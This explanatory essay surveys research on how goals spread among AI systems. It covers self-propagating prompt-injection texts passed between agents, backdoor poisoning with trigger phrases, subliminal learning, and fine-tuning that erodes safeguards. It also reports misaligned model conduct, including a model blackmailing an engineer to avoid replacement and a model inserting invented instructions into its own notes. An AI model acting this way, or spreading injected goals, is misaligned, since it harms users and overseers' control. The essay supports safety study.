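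This defence takes little effort and seems to work well against texts of this kind, which must contain open instructions to copy them. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that it might work less well against a text that tricks an agent into ignoring its system prompt. It could also make agents refuse ordinary requests, such as to tell the next shift to keep making backups.

### A bias that no message mentions

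The warning also might not help against an influence that the agents can't see. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, March 2026) studied one such influence. Language models have some associations that make no sense to a person. For example, a system prompt with an instruction to love the number 613 makes Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

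The researchers arranged six agents in a line and told the first to share its love of a number with the second. The second then wrote to the third, and so on. They threw out the conversations that mentioned the animal, less than 1% of the total, and asked each agent for its favourite animal.

Talking about any number can change the answers, so the fair comparison is with numbers picked at random. In the first agent, the numbers chosen for the lion produced on average 20 times as many lion answers as random numbers did, but in the last agent they produced only about twice as many. Of the ten animals tested, six still showed a statistically significant difference at the fourth agent, five at the fifth and three at the sixth. Ten such tests would produce half a false positive on average, so three is probably more than luck, but little of the bias is left by then.

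A more worrying version used numbers that made the model slightly more or less truthful. In a line of three agents, switching between the two kinds of number changed the first agent's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions by 1 percentage point, and the third's by 0.4 points. Weckbecker and colleagues call these effects modest. The associations also differ between models, so the bias would probably disappear sooner in a team of agents that run different models.

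### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of users at its peak, is the obvious place to look for a mind virus outside the lab. Papadopoulos and colleagues first built a private replica and let six agents fill it with posts. To spread there, a text had to persuade an agent that was browsing, stay in that agent's files, and reappear in a new post that would persuade another reader.

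No text spread from one agent to the next twice in a row, even after extensive breeding. Some posts did infect their first reader, but that agent then mixed the message with other things it had been reading when it wrote its own post, and the next reader ignored it. In one case, a short, practical request to welcome newcomers became a meditation on consciousness. The researchers had some success only when they used ordinary malicious software, instead of the agent, to copy the text into SOUL.md. This version reached another agent about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% of the time with GPT-5.4.

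They also searched 1.4 million posts made on the real Moltbook up to 18 March 2026. After they removed a spam campaign and filtered the rest, about 2,000 posts by 400 accounts looked like attempts to start something. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at the same regular intervals. A few other agents did what the posts asked, but they stopped when the seven accounts did. An invented religion called Crustafarianism persisted slightly better, as other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But it was also popular with people, some of whom may have told their agents about it.

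The search began with explicit phrases, such as requests to repost, so it could have missed something subtler. Still, it is unsurprising that nothing spread widely, because an attacker who wants to reach every agent on an open network can flood the site with posts. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect mind viruses to be more useful inside companies, where an outsider may be able to reach only one agent and has to rely on it to reach the others.

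### Grok and MechaHitler

In a public case from July 2025, an unwanted text came back without anyone designing it to. The case involved Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

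xAI apologised and blamed a different change. Its statement, which appears in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, says that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back some old instructions. These made Grok susceptible to what X users were posting, including extremist views, according to the part of the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody outside xAI can easily tell how much each change contributed.

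xAI took the chatbot offline, and many of the posts disappeared. The name then returned by another route, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described on 15 July. When people asked the new version, Grok 4, for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web. There it found the viral meme about MechaHitler and gave that as its answer. xAI responded by adding an instruction that Grok shouldn't trust outside sources about its own identity.

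This wasn't a mind virus, because the meme didn't lead Grok to ask anyone to pass it on. People spread the name because they found it funny or appalling, and Grok then found it when searching for itself. But the meme does pass the test of returning after a disturbance. Deleting the original posts didn't remove it, because the name was already in other people's posts.

Instructions can also appear in a memory file without any outside source. In September 2026, Willison discussed an OpenAI report about a model that was still in training. The model had to summarise its progress on a routine programming task so that it could continue. It added invented instructions to the summary, telling itself that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots, then went back to work without mentioning them. OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour. An agent's notes to itself can evidently mutate, though in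 this case a later summary left the invented instructions out.

### Newer models

The models in the mind-virus experiments are no longer the latest. OpenAI has followed GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 and Astra, and Claude Haiku 5.5 appeared in October 2026. Developers have also worked to prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find such weaknesses before release. OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable to it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when a feature called auto mode was checking their actions. Willison wanted more independent evidence. Less than three weeks later, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting malicious code past Opus 5 and auto mode about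 80% of the time, though his method didn't depend on hidden instructions.

Those tests concern attacks on one agent at a time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tested whether a goal could spread among assistants that never communicate directly. In its simulated workplaces and households, each person had an assistant that read and wrote documents, which people shared with one another. One document contained hidden instructions to pursue a goal, ranging from a harmless preference for Coca-Cola to running an attacker's software. The goal reached 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

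With each of the four models, the goal passed from the first assistant to at least one more in most runs. No text did this on the Moltbook replica without malicious software. But an outside service helped the attack by restoring the original text at each step. Without that service, assistants paraphrased the instructions or left parts out, and the attack weakened each time it passed to another assistant. A company could cut off this help by preventing its assistants from sending documents to unknown services.

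Unlike the ideologies, which faded, the goal often outlasted the instruction to copy it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants picked up the goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to spread it. The goal probably lasted better than the ideologies because a preference for one brand of cola is easier to paraphrase accurately than a theory of why one country should lead the world.

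Newer models may make such attacks more expensive to develop without preventing them. The researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to find instructions that spread reliably among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, but they note that Luna had looked about as resistant at a similar stage.

A successful attack can be hard to clean up because the documents stay in circulation. In one large simulation, a single document led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after the first. Clearing an assistant's memory does little good if the assistant then opens the same document again. Screening text before it enters memory is more promising. One off-the-shelf program caught every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones, so it would sometimes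 block real instructions from users.

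## Do published weights carry goals forward?

Model weights spread because people want to use them, whereas a text spreads among AI agents only if it leads each agent to copy it. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. One copy on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, is Microsoft AI's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), which still includes the original announcement.

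Training shapes how a model behaves, and the model behaves much the same way on every computer that runs the file. If training gave it a steady tendency to steer people towards some outcome, every copy has that tendency, even if the developer has changed its mind or gone out of business. In this basic sense, published weights can clearly carry a goal forward. It is less clear whether the goal could adapt as the file spreads, as some of the mind-virus texts did, or whether it would survive the changes people make to the models they download.

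### Exact copies can't adapt

Artificial life researcher Arend Hintze tested whether language models can evolve. Evolution by natural selection requires offspring that can also reproduce, inherited variation, and differences in how many descendants the variants leave. Copying a weights file produces no variation, so an AI agent that copied its own file to another machine would replicate without evolving (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*).

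To get variation, Hintze built models that train their offspring from scratch. Each model's genome is a string of text. Software that Hintze calls "the box" runs the string as a program, which creates a blank network and trains it on the same string until the network has more or less memorised it. The box then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!" and the model writes out the string, choosing each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned. Any errors in this copy are mutations. The box stops models from reading their parents' files, so they can't just copy the weights.

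The first model was tiny, with about 1.2 million weights, and had a genome of 1,791 characters that Claude Opus 5.5 had written. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring genomes from each model, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 all had fatal errors, such as saving the new model under a name the box didn't accept. The line survived because each model had 20 tries. With only one offspring per model, it would have had about a 37% chance of getting through all three rounds (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.70).

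A second genome included comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. A mutation in one comment changed "ever" to "evs." and did no harm. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited the change.

Selection also made the models better at copying themselves. Hintze started a population of 100 with a deliberately poor copier, which reproduced its genome exactly only 5.5% of the time. Every model had the same computing budget, so those that needed less compute to train could leave more offspring. After 16 generations the rate was 92%, because of two mutations that made the network slightly wider and faster to learn. In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents only by how little compute they used in training. A mutant that barely trained took over, and the population died out because the mutant's offspring couldn't reproduce.

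Material that didn't help a model reproduce tended to decay. One genome carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated, and the model could answer 84 of the questions. A goal that didn't help such a lineage reproduce would probably decay too.

Hintze also let some models pass on their weights directly, using a program that made small random changes to each copy. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out, but 12 stopped mutating. In each of the 12, a chance error had turned the instruction to mutate into a comment. Models with this error took over because they had no defective offspring, but without mutations they could no longer evolve.

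### The cost of teaching a child

A large model can't write out everything it knows as a genome, so its offspring would have to learn from samples of its writing. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights and is one of the smallest language models available. The child learned from 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of its parent's text, which took about two days on a rented data-centre chip or three on a gaming card. The child copied the genome well, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning it beat chance by only about a third as much as its parent did.

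More training would help, but perhaps not enough. The curve that best fits the results levels off at about 41% of the parent's lead, although a straight line fits equally well. Training each child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a population of 100 would take about four and a half years on one gaming card. The smallest model that wrote a working genome when asked was 45 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B. Hintze concludes that replication by teaching is currently technically and economically infeasible for large models.

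The cost is the weaker part of this argument, since someone with 100 gaming graphics cards could produce that generation in about two weeks, and computing keeps getting cheaper. The loss of knowledge is harder to overcome because Hintze expects every generation to lose some more knowledge.

Hintze did not test a method that copies the weights exactly and then trains the copy further on text that is itself inherited and varied. People already do something similar with published models, except that they choose the text.

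### Family trees

People adapt a published model by training it further (fine-tuning), adding a small file called an adapter, or storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware (quantization). They can also merge models by combining their weights, but *Model Merging* (2026) explains that this works only if the models descend from the same base.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 children had children of their own.

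Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect, because two siblings would usually go wrong in different places, so the changes must tend to run in the same direction. About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms may have forbidden this. Children also supported fewer languages, mostly keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long. These trends are more like Sperber's reconstruction than random drift, although Laufer and colleagues call them "drift".

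The comparison covers labels and documentation rather than behaviour. A model whose label lists only English may still write good French. Software writes some of the documentation, which could make siblings look more alike than they are. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on the site lacked any record of their ancestry, though a model's weights are often enough to identify its parent.

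Selection is clearer in which models people choose to build on. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the share of new derivatives based on Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. People seem to want models that are capable, small and free of legal restrictions. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads, although automated software inflates the count for small models. Some people also select against safeguards. Analyses cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found many models that people had fine-tuned to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

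Few people choose Qwen for its outlook, but the outlook comes with the model. Biologists say a gene hitchhikes when it becomes common because it sits close to a useful one, and a model's tendencies can spread in the same way. In Hintze's experiments, hitchhiking traits decayed because each generation had to write them out again. Copying a weights file preserves every tendency, including those nobody has noticed, so they decay only if later training changes them.

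### What survives further training

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied this in reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on people's preferences. One developer had used the same preference data to make two reward models, one from Llama and one from Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way.

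Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs on identical data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 human preferences to largely remove it, and that many still didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of the others. A pair that another team had trained by a different method still differed after more than 630,000 preferences. Preferring the word "freedom" falls far short of having a goal. But reward models help to train other models, so a leaning like this could spread to models that aren't derived from Llama.

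Tendencies that developers add after pretraining seem to be less durable. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples behaved better at first but got worse faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

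Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiffer spring stretches less. In a language model, the size of each dataset plays the part of stiffness:

size of dataset 1 × change in fit to dataset 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × change in fit to dataset 2

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the set of safety examples, a small amount of new training should disturb what the model learned from the safety examples about 1,000 times as much as what it learned from pretraining. The derivation assumes that the data are distributed in a particular way, and the experiments used models that are now old and small. The experiments also used new examples chosen to undo the earlier training, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't select examples for that purpose.

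Even so, ordinary fine-tuning has a similar effect. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models to update their knowledge, scores on an instruction-following test fell by roughly 8 to 15 points. Abilities that came from pretraining hardly changed. The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it declined during fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Some correlation is expected, because a skill that never improved in post-training has no improvement to lose.

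Some effects of the earlier training persist. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models whose behaviour had returned to where it started, so testing only behaviour would have missed these effects. The models still assigned higher probability to the text from their earlier fine-tuning than the original model did, and those with more of that training relearned the behaviour faster.

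These results are a problem for developers who rely on late training to make a model refuse dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text instead, so that later users have less of it to recover.

### Recalling a model

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block abusers, improve the safeguards or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the company loses each of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The company can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

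Google had both kinds of control problem with Gemma. In autumn 2025 the model invented criminal allegations against the US senator Marsha Blackburn, and Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, as Android Authority reported in *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). In a letter quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), the senator objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but Google could have shut down only the models it hosted.

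By contrast, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The company has promised to preserve the weights, so the model still exists, but Anthropic decides who can use it.

Developers who want to publish weights can reduce the risk by releasing them in stages, starting with a small group. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also describes ways to watermark weights so that a copy remains recognisable after someone modifies it. Watermarks help people find copies but don't remove them.

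Most published models lose their influence because people move on to better ones. In January 2025, Llama models handled 37% of the text processed by open models on OpenRouter, a service that runs models for customers. A year later, none was among the service's ten most-used open models, according to Lambert and Brand. Far fewer people on OpenRouter were using Llama, even though anyone who had downloaded it could still run it.

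### Deleting, copying and retraining

After someone deletes a published model, it comes back only if people upload it again, as they did with WizardLM 2. If someone retrains the model instead, nothing in the file detects or reverses the change. If further training does bring back an old tendency, it will probably be one from pretraining, so a model that its developer wanted to refuse dangerous requests might go back to answering them.

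Weights survive exact copying better than any text or institution. A file can still be identical after 20,000 copies. Fine-tuned copies preserve a model's tendencies less reliably, especially those the developer added late.

A single copy is easy to redirect. A few hundred training examples may be enough to weaken its safeguards, and a new system prompt can change its task without any training. But this doesn't affect the other copies, whose owners may not know about the change. A correction has the best chance of spreading if the developer of a popular base model makes it before publishing the model. More than two-thirds of new derivatives are based on Qwen, so a change to its next release could reach more models than years of work on the existing copies.

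## Does text about AI, or written by AI, shape how later models behave?

A retired model can still influence its successors through text. People post a chatbot's strangest answers online, journalists write about them, and developers collect all of this text to train later models. The training data also includes decades of science fiction about murderous computers, along with papers by safety researchers on how an AI system might deceive its makers. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model behaves badly because its training text describes AI behaving badly.

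Even if text does shape a later model's behavior, the model may not have acquired a goal from it. A model trained on many stories about scheming computers may have learned only what usually comes next in such a story, and may act it out when a situation resembles one. A model that had adopted the goal would also pursue it in situations unlike the stories, and would tend to keep pursuing it when later training discouraged it. Few experiments were designed to distinguish these possibilities, but several provide evidence about them.

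### Four versions of one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The baseline was trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second model, they removed documents about AI or menacing non-human minds, which made up about 9% of the text. The other two models were trained on the baseline's text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots. These documents showed AI systems facing a tempting choice and behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

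The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. For 2,671 questions, the synthetic documents described similar situations, with thousands of documents per question. The researchers wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

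| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The effect of bad examples was small and did not carry over. The model that scored 51% had lost the baseline's slight preference for behaving well, but its score doesn't suggest that it preferred to misbehave, because random guessing would give 50%.

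The filtered model outperformed the baseline on both sets of questions, so it is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed praise and neutral description along with frightening stories, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating other documents, so it is hard to tell which part of the removed text mattered.

After post-training, with a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The model with bad examples now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Adding bad examples only near the end of pretraining did leave the model worse after post-training, so timing seems to matter too.

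The test measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, which is close to measuring how the model describes AI assistants. A model could score well by learning that AI systems in such dilemmas usually pick the responsible option. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary by chance.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers used midtraining, an extra training stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same number about badly behaved AI, while a third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics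 and code, with no safety training.

On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold in tests that were less like the documents. In conversations, both copies trained on extra documents about AI did at least as well as the copy trained without them, and on most tests they did about equally well. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on the bad examples did best. When the three copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

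OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made misbehaviour a more prominent subject, so that the model learned more easily from later training. If so, the documents affected the model without giving it a goal, since stories with opposite morals produced much the same result. The test may also have used too little fiction, at 340 million tokens, to change a model of this size.

### Blackmail and science fiction

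In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a fictional company. An agent with access to the company's email learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), and models from other developers sometimes did the same.

Euronews (2026) quoted the company's belief that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether some part of post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. As a result, when the model worked as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on expectations of how an AI behaves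 that it had learned in pretraining. They think it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction.

In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have linked good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, and to have had less effect on what the model expects of other AI systems.

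Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AI systems that behave well, none written with blackmail in mind, and it misbehaved less. A larger set combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Training on this set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

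These results show that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but not that fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories might help even if the model had never read a bad one. Testing the claim directly would mean retraining the model without science fiction, which would be enormously expensive. In October 2026, the online magazine Silicon Canals corrected an article that had treated the connection as proved.

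In one transcript, the agent reasoned that being switched off would end its ability to serve American interests, a goal that came from the test scenario. The Next Web (2026) suggested that the model had matched a pattern from its training data and that there was no need to suppose it had a goal, which is probably too simple. If fiction contributed anything, it was an example of what an AI does when someone threatens to stop it. A model can be dangerous when it combines a goal from its user's instructions with a method from a novel, even if neither text contains both.

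Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the difference between learning to behave well in one kind of situation and learning to behave well in general. Anthropic trained it on situations built like the blackmail test, and it almost stopped blackmailing. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on examples in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma improved behavior in a wider range of situations. In experiments on Sonnet 4, 3 million tokens of this advice improved test scores as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

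Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. According to Silicon Canals, a footnote puts Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate at just under 1% and acknowledges that later models may have read about the test during pretraining. A model that recognises the test may know which response is expected.

### Raising a model on good examples

Some developers now deliberately add good examples to training data, and researchers disagree about when to start. Tice and colleagues found little benefit in starting early. After post-training, their model chose the misaligned answer 13.2% of the time if it had been trained on good examples throughout pretraining, and 15.2% of the time if it had been trained on about a tenth as many, only at the very end.

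Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a corpus, including all the documents a program had rated harmful. In each comment, an assistant reflected in the first person on the text so far, in light of a written constitution. They trained one model on these comments from the start of pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end.

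The model that had started early followed the constitution more closely and made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the comments had never addressed. On those dilemmas, it beat the late starter by about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion weights and 19 points at 3 billion, though the larger model was also trained on five times as much text. The late starter was at least as good at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that late examples may be enough to teach a particular response, and that models learn broader values better when the examples start early.

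The early comments helped much less if post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers in the same assistant's voice. Pretraining had taught the models to imitate this assistant along with everyone else in the corpus, and whether they adopted its persona depended on post-training.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how firmly such training instills values, using an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One model was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that gives work to the qualified crews with the fewest voyages and never mentions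 cost. Another was trained on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crews.

The researchers then trained both models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. In later tests where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Up to this point, the documents seemed to have given each model a goal.

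The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted what the model had read. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Yet the first model could still recall the charter's clauses, and in conversation it expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but then picked the cheapest crew.

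The model had learned to talk about the charter from the documents, and 164 examples were enough to make it mostly stop pursuing the goal while still describing the charter as before. This exposes a weakness in any check that relies on asking a model about its values, although the setting is artificial and the researchers ran most versions only once.

### How many planted documents?

Planting a narrow response takes much less text. In 2025 Souly and colleagues trained models of several sizes on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its prompt, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the number of planted documents mattered more than their share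 of the corpus.

Changing a general tendency has taken far more text. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI came to 14 million tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion, although they got most of the benefit by adding just 500 million late in training. Baines and colleagues found that training on up to 50 million tokens about the charter had no effect on the smallest model they tried. None of these experiments was designed to find the smallest amount of text that works, so they don't rule out that a few well-chosen documents would have a broad effect.

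An attacker who wanted to plant a broad goal would face the same difficulty as the developers, because a small amount of later training could override it. A response to a hidden trigger phrase is more likely to survive later training, because post-training examples are unlikely to contradict it if the developer doesn't know the phrase.

### Sydney after Bing

Sydney was the code name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. It became notorious for emotional outbursts, including a declaration of love to a *New York Times* reporter. Within weeks, Microsoft changed the service so that users could no longer bring out the character, but conversations with Sydney had already spread across blogs, social networks and newspapers.

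For *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) asked twelve models to write fables about pairs of animals, such as a turtle and a hedgehog, with hidden meanings about topics like how humans and AI might live together. Each model wrote some fables with no system prompt, some with Bing's long, leaked original prompt, and some with only "You are Sydney". The collection contains about 4,500 texts.

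The three-word prompt often worked better than Bing's original prompt. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests with Bing's prompt, but readily played Sydney with only the three words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that it was Claude when given Bing's prompt, but still wrote the fables.

The original Sydney often strung together nearly identical sentences, probably because of a fault in how Bing generated text. Newer models don't have this fault, but Sonnet 4.5 wrote similar sentences when playing Sydney, in a fable where a character might admit "I'm overwhelmed. I'm scattered. I'm insecure." The repetition may have become part of the Sydney character that newer models imitate.

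Milička and Bednářová attribute the newer models' performance to texts by and about Sydney in their training data. This is very plausible, since three words are unlikely to convey a personality to a model that wasn't trained on any text about it. But they did not trace any of the fables to particular documents, and fairy tales are repetitive anyway. Their collection includes two OpenAI models from Sydney's generation, which would make a useful comparison if somebody counted the repetitions.

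The Sydney character has outlived the model that first produced it. Anyone can call up this character, with its strong views about humans, by typing its name, and it now includes whatever journalists and bloggers said about it. It is doubtful that the original Sydney wanted anything, and the fables contain no evidence that the new one tries to return when nobody asks for it. In this respect it is like the Rule of Saint Benedict on a library shelf, which has no effect until someone reads it, except that the model that stores Sydney can also act as the character.

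### Preferences hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, unlike the cases above, the training text seems to have nothing to do with the trait it transmits. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues gave a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose the owl. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from number lists from a teacher that had been trained on insecure code.

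Weckbecker and colleagues passed similar biases between agents in conversation, and the biases faded. Training a student model on the numbers changes its weights, so the bias remains after the numbers are removed.

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student started with the same weights, and the teacher's have since shifted by a small amount d. Let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One small training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by

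η × JᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's shift d is η × |Jd|², which can't be negative because it contains a square. So the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away, whatever the inputs are about. If the student started with different weights, its J would be different and the square would disappear.

The proof covers one small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed. A teacher that loves owls because of a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the explanation applies only if the prompt acts like a small change in the weights. Researchers have proposed several more specific mechanisms. One is that the words and numbers a model produces are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Another is that the signal comes from the few places where teachers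 with different preferences would have chosen different numbers.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on context. In one test, a student named the wolf about 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with an empty prompt. The untrained model named it 9% of the time.

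In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) accept that ordinary full fine-tuning transmits little at this scale, but reject the claim that LoRA causes the transmission. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, and a student with the smallest possible adapter named it 87% of the time. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened transmission in larger adapters. With far more lists, even full fine-tuning could transmit the preference. Feng and colleagues suspect that anything pushing a model towards a simple solution strengthens transmission, perhaps because a preference for cats is a simpler way to produce the right numbers than memorising thousands of lists.

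Their correction is convincing, though they reported each student at the training speed that gave the strongest effect, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical one. It also gives developers an unpleasant choice, because small adapters and penalties are standard ways to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much. Asking the student directly may not reveal the problem, because many students said their favourite animal was "Qwen", the name of the model, but still put the teacher's animal in their stories.

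The effect extends beyond text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained on numerical labels a teacher model had produced for an unrelated task, and that picked up part of the teacher's preference for certain images.

Even selection can transmit a preference. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers start with existing pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. They give a model a system prompt, such as one about loving owls, and score each pair by how much the prompt shifts the model towards the better answer:

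score = log(better ÷ worse, with the prompt) − log(better ÷ worse, without it)

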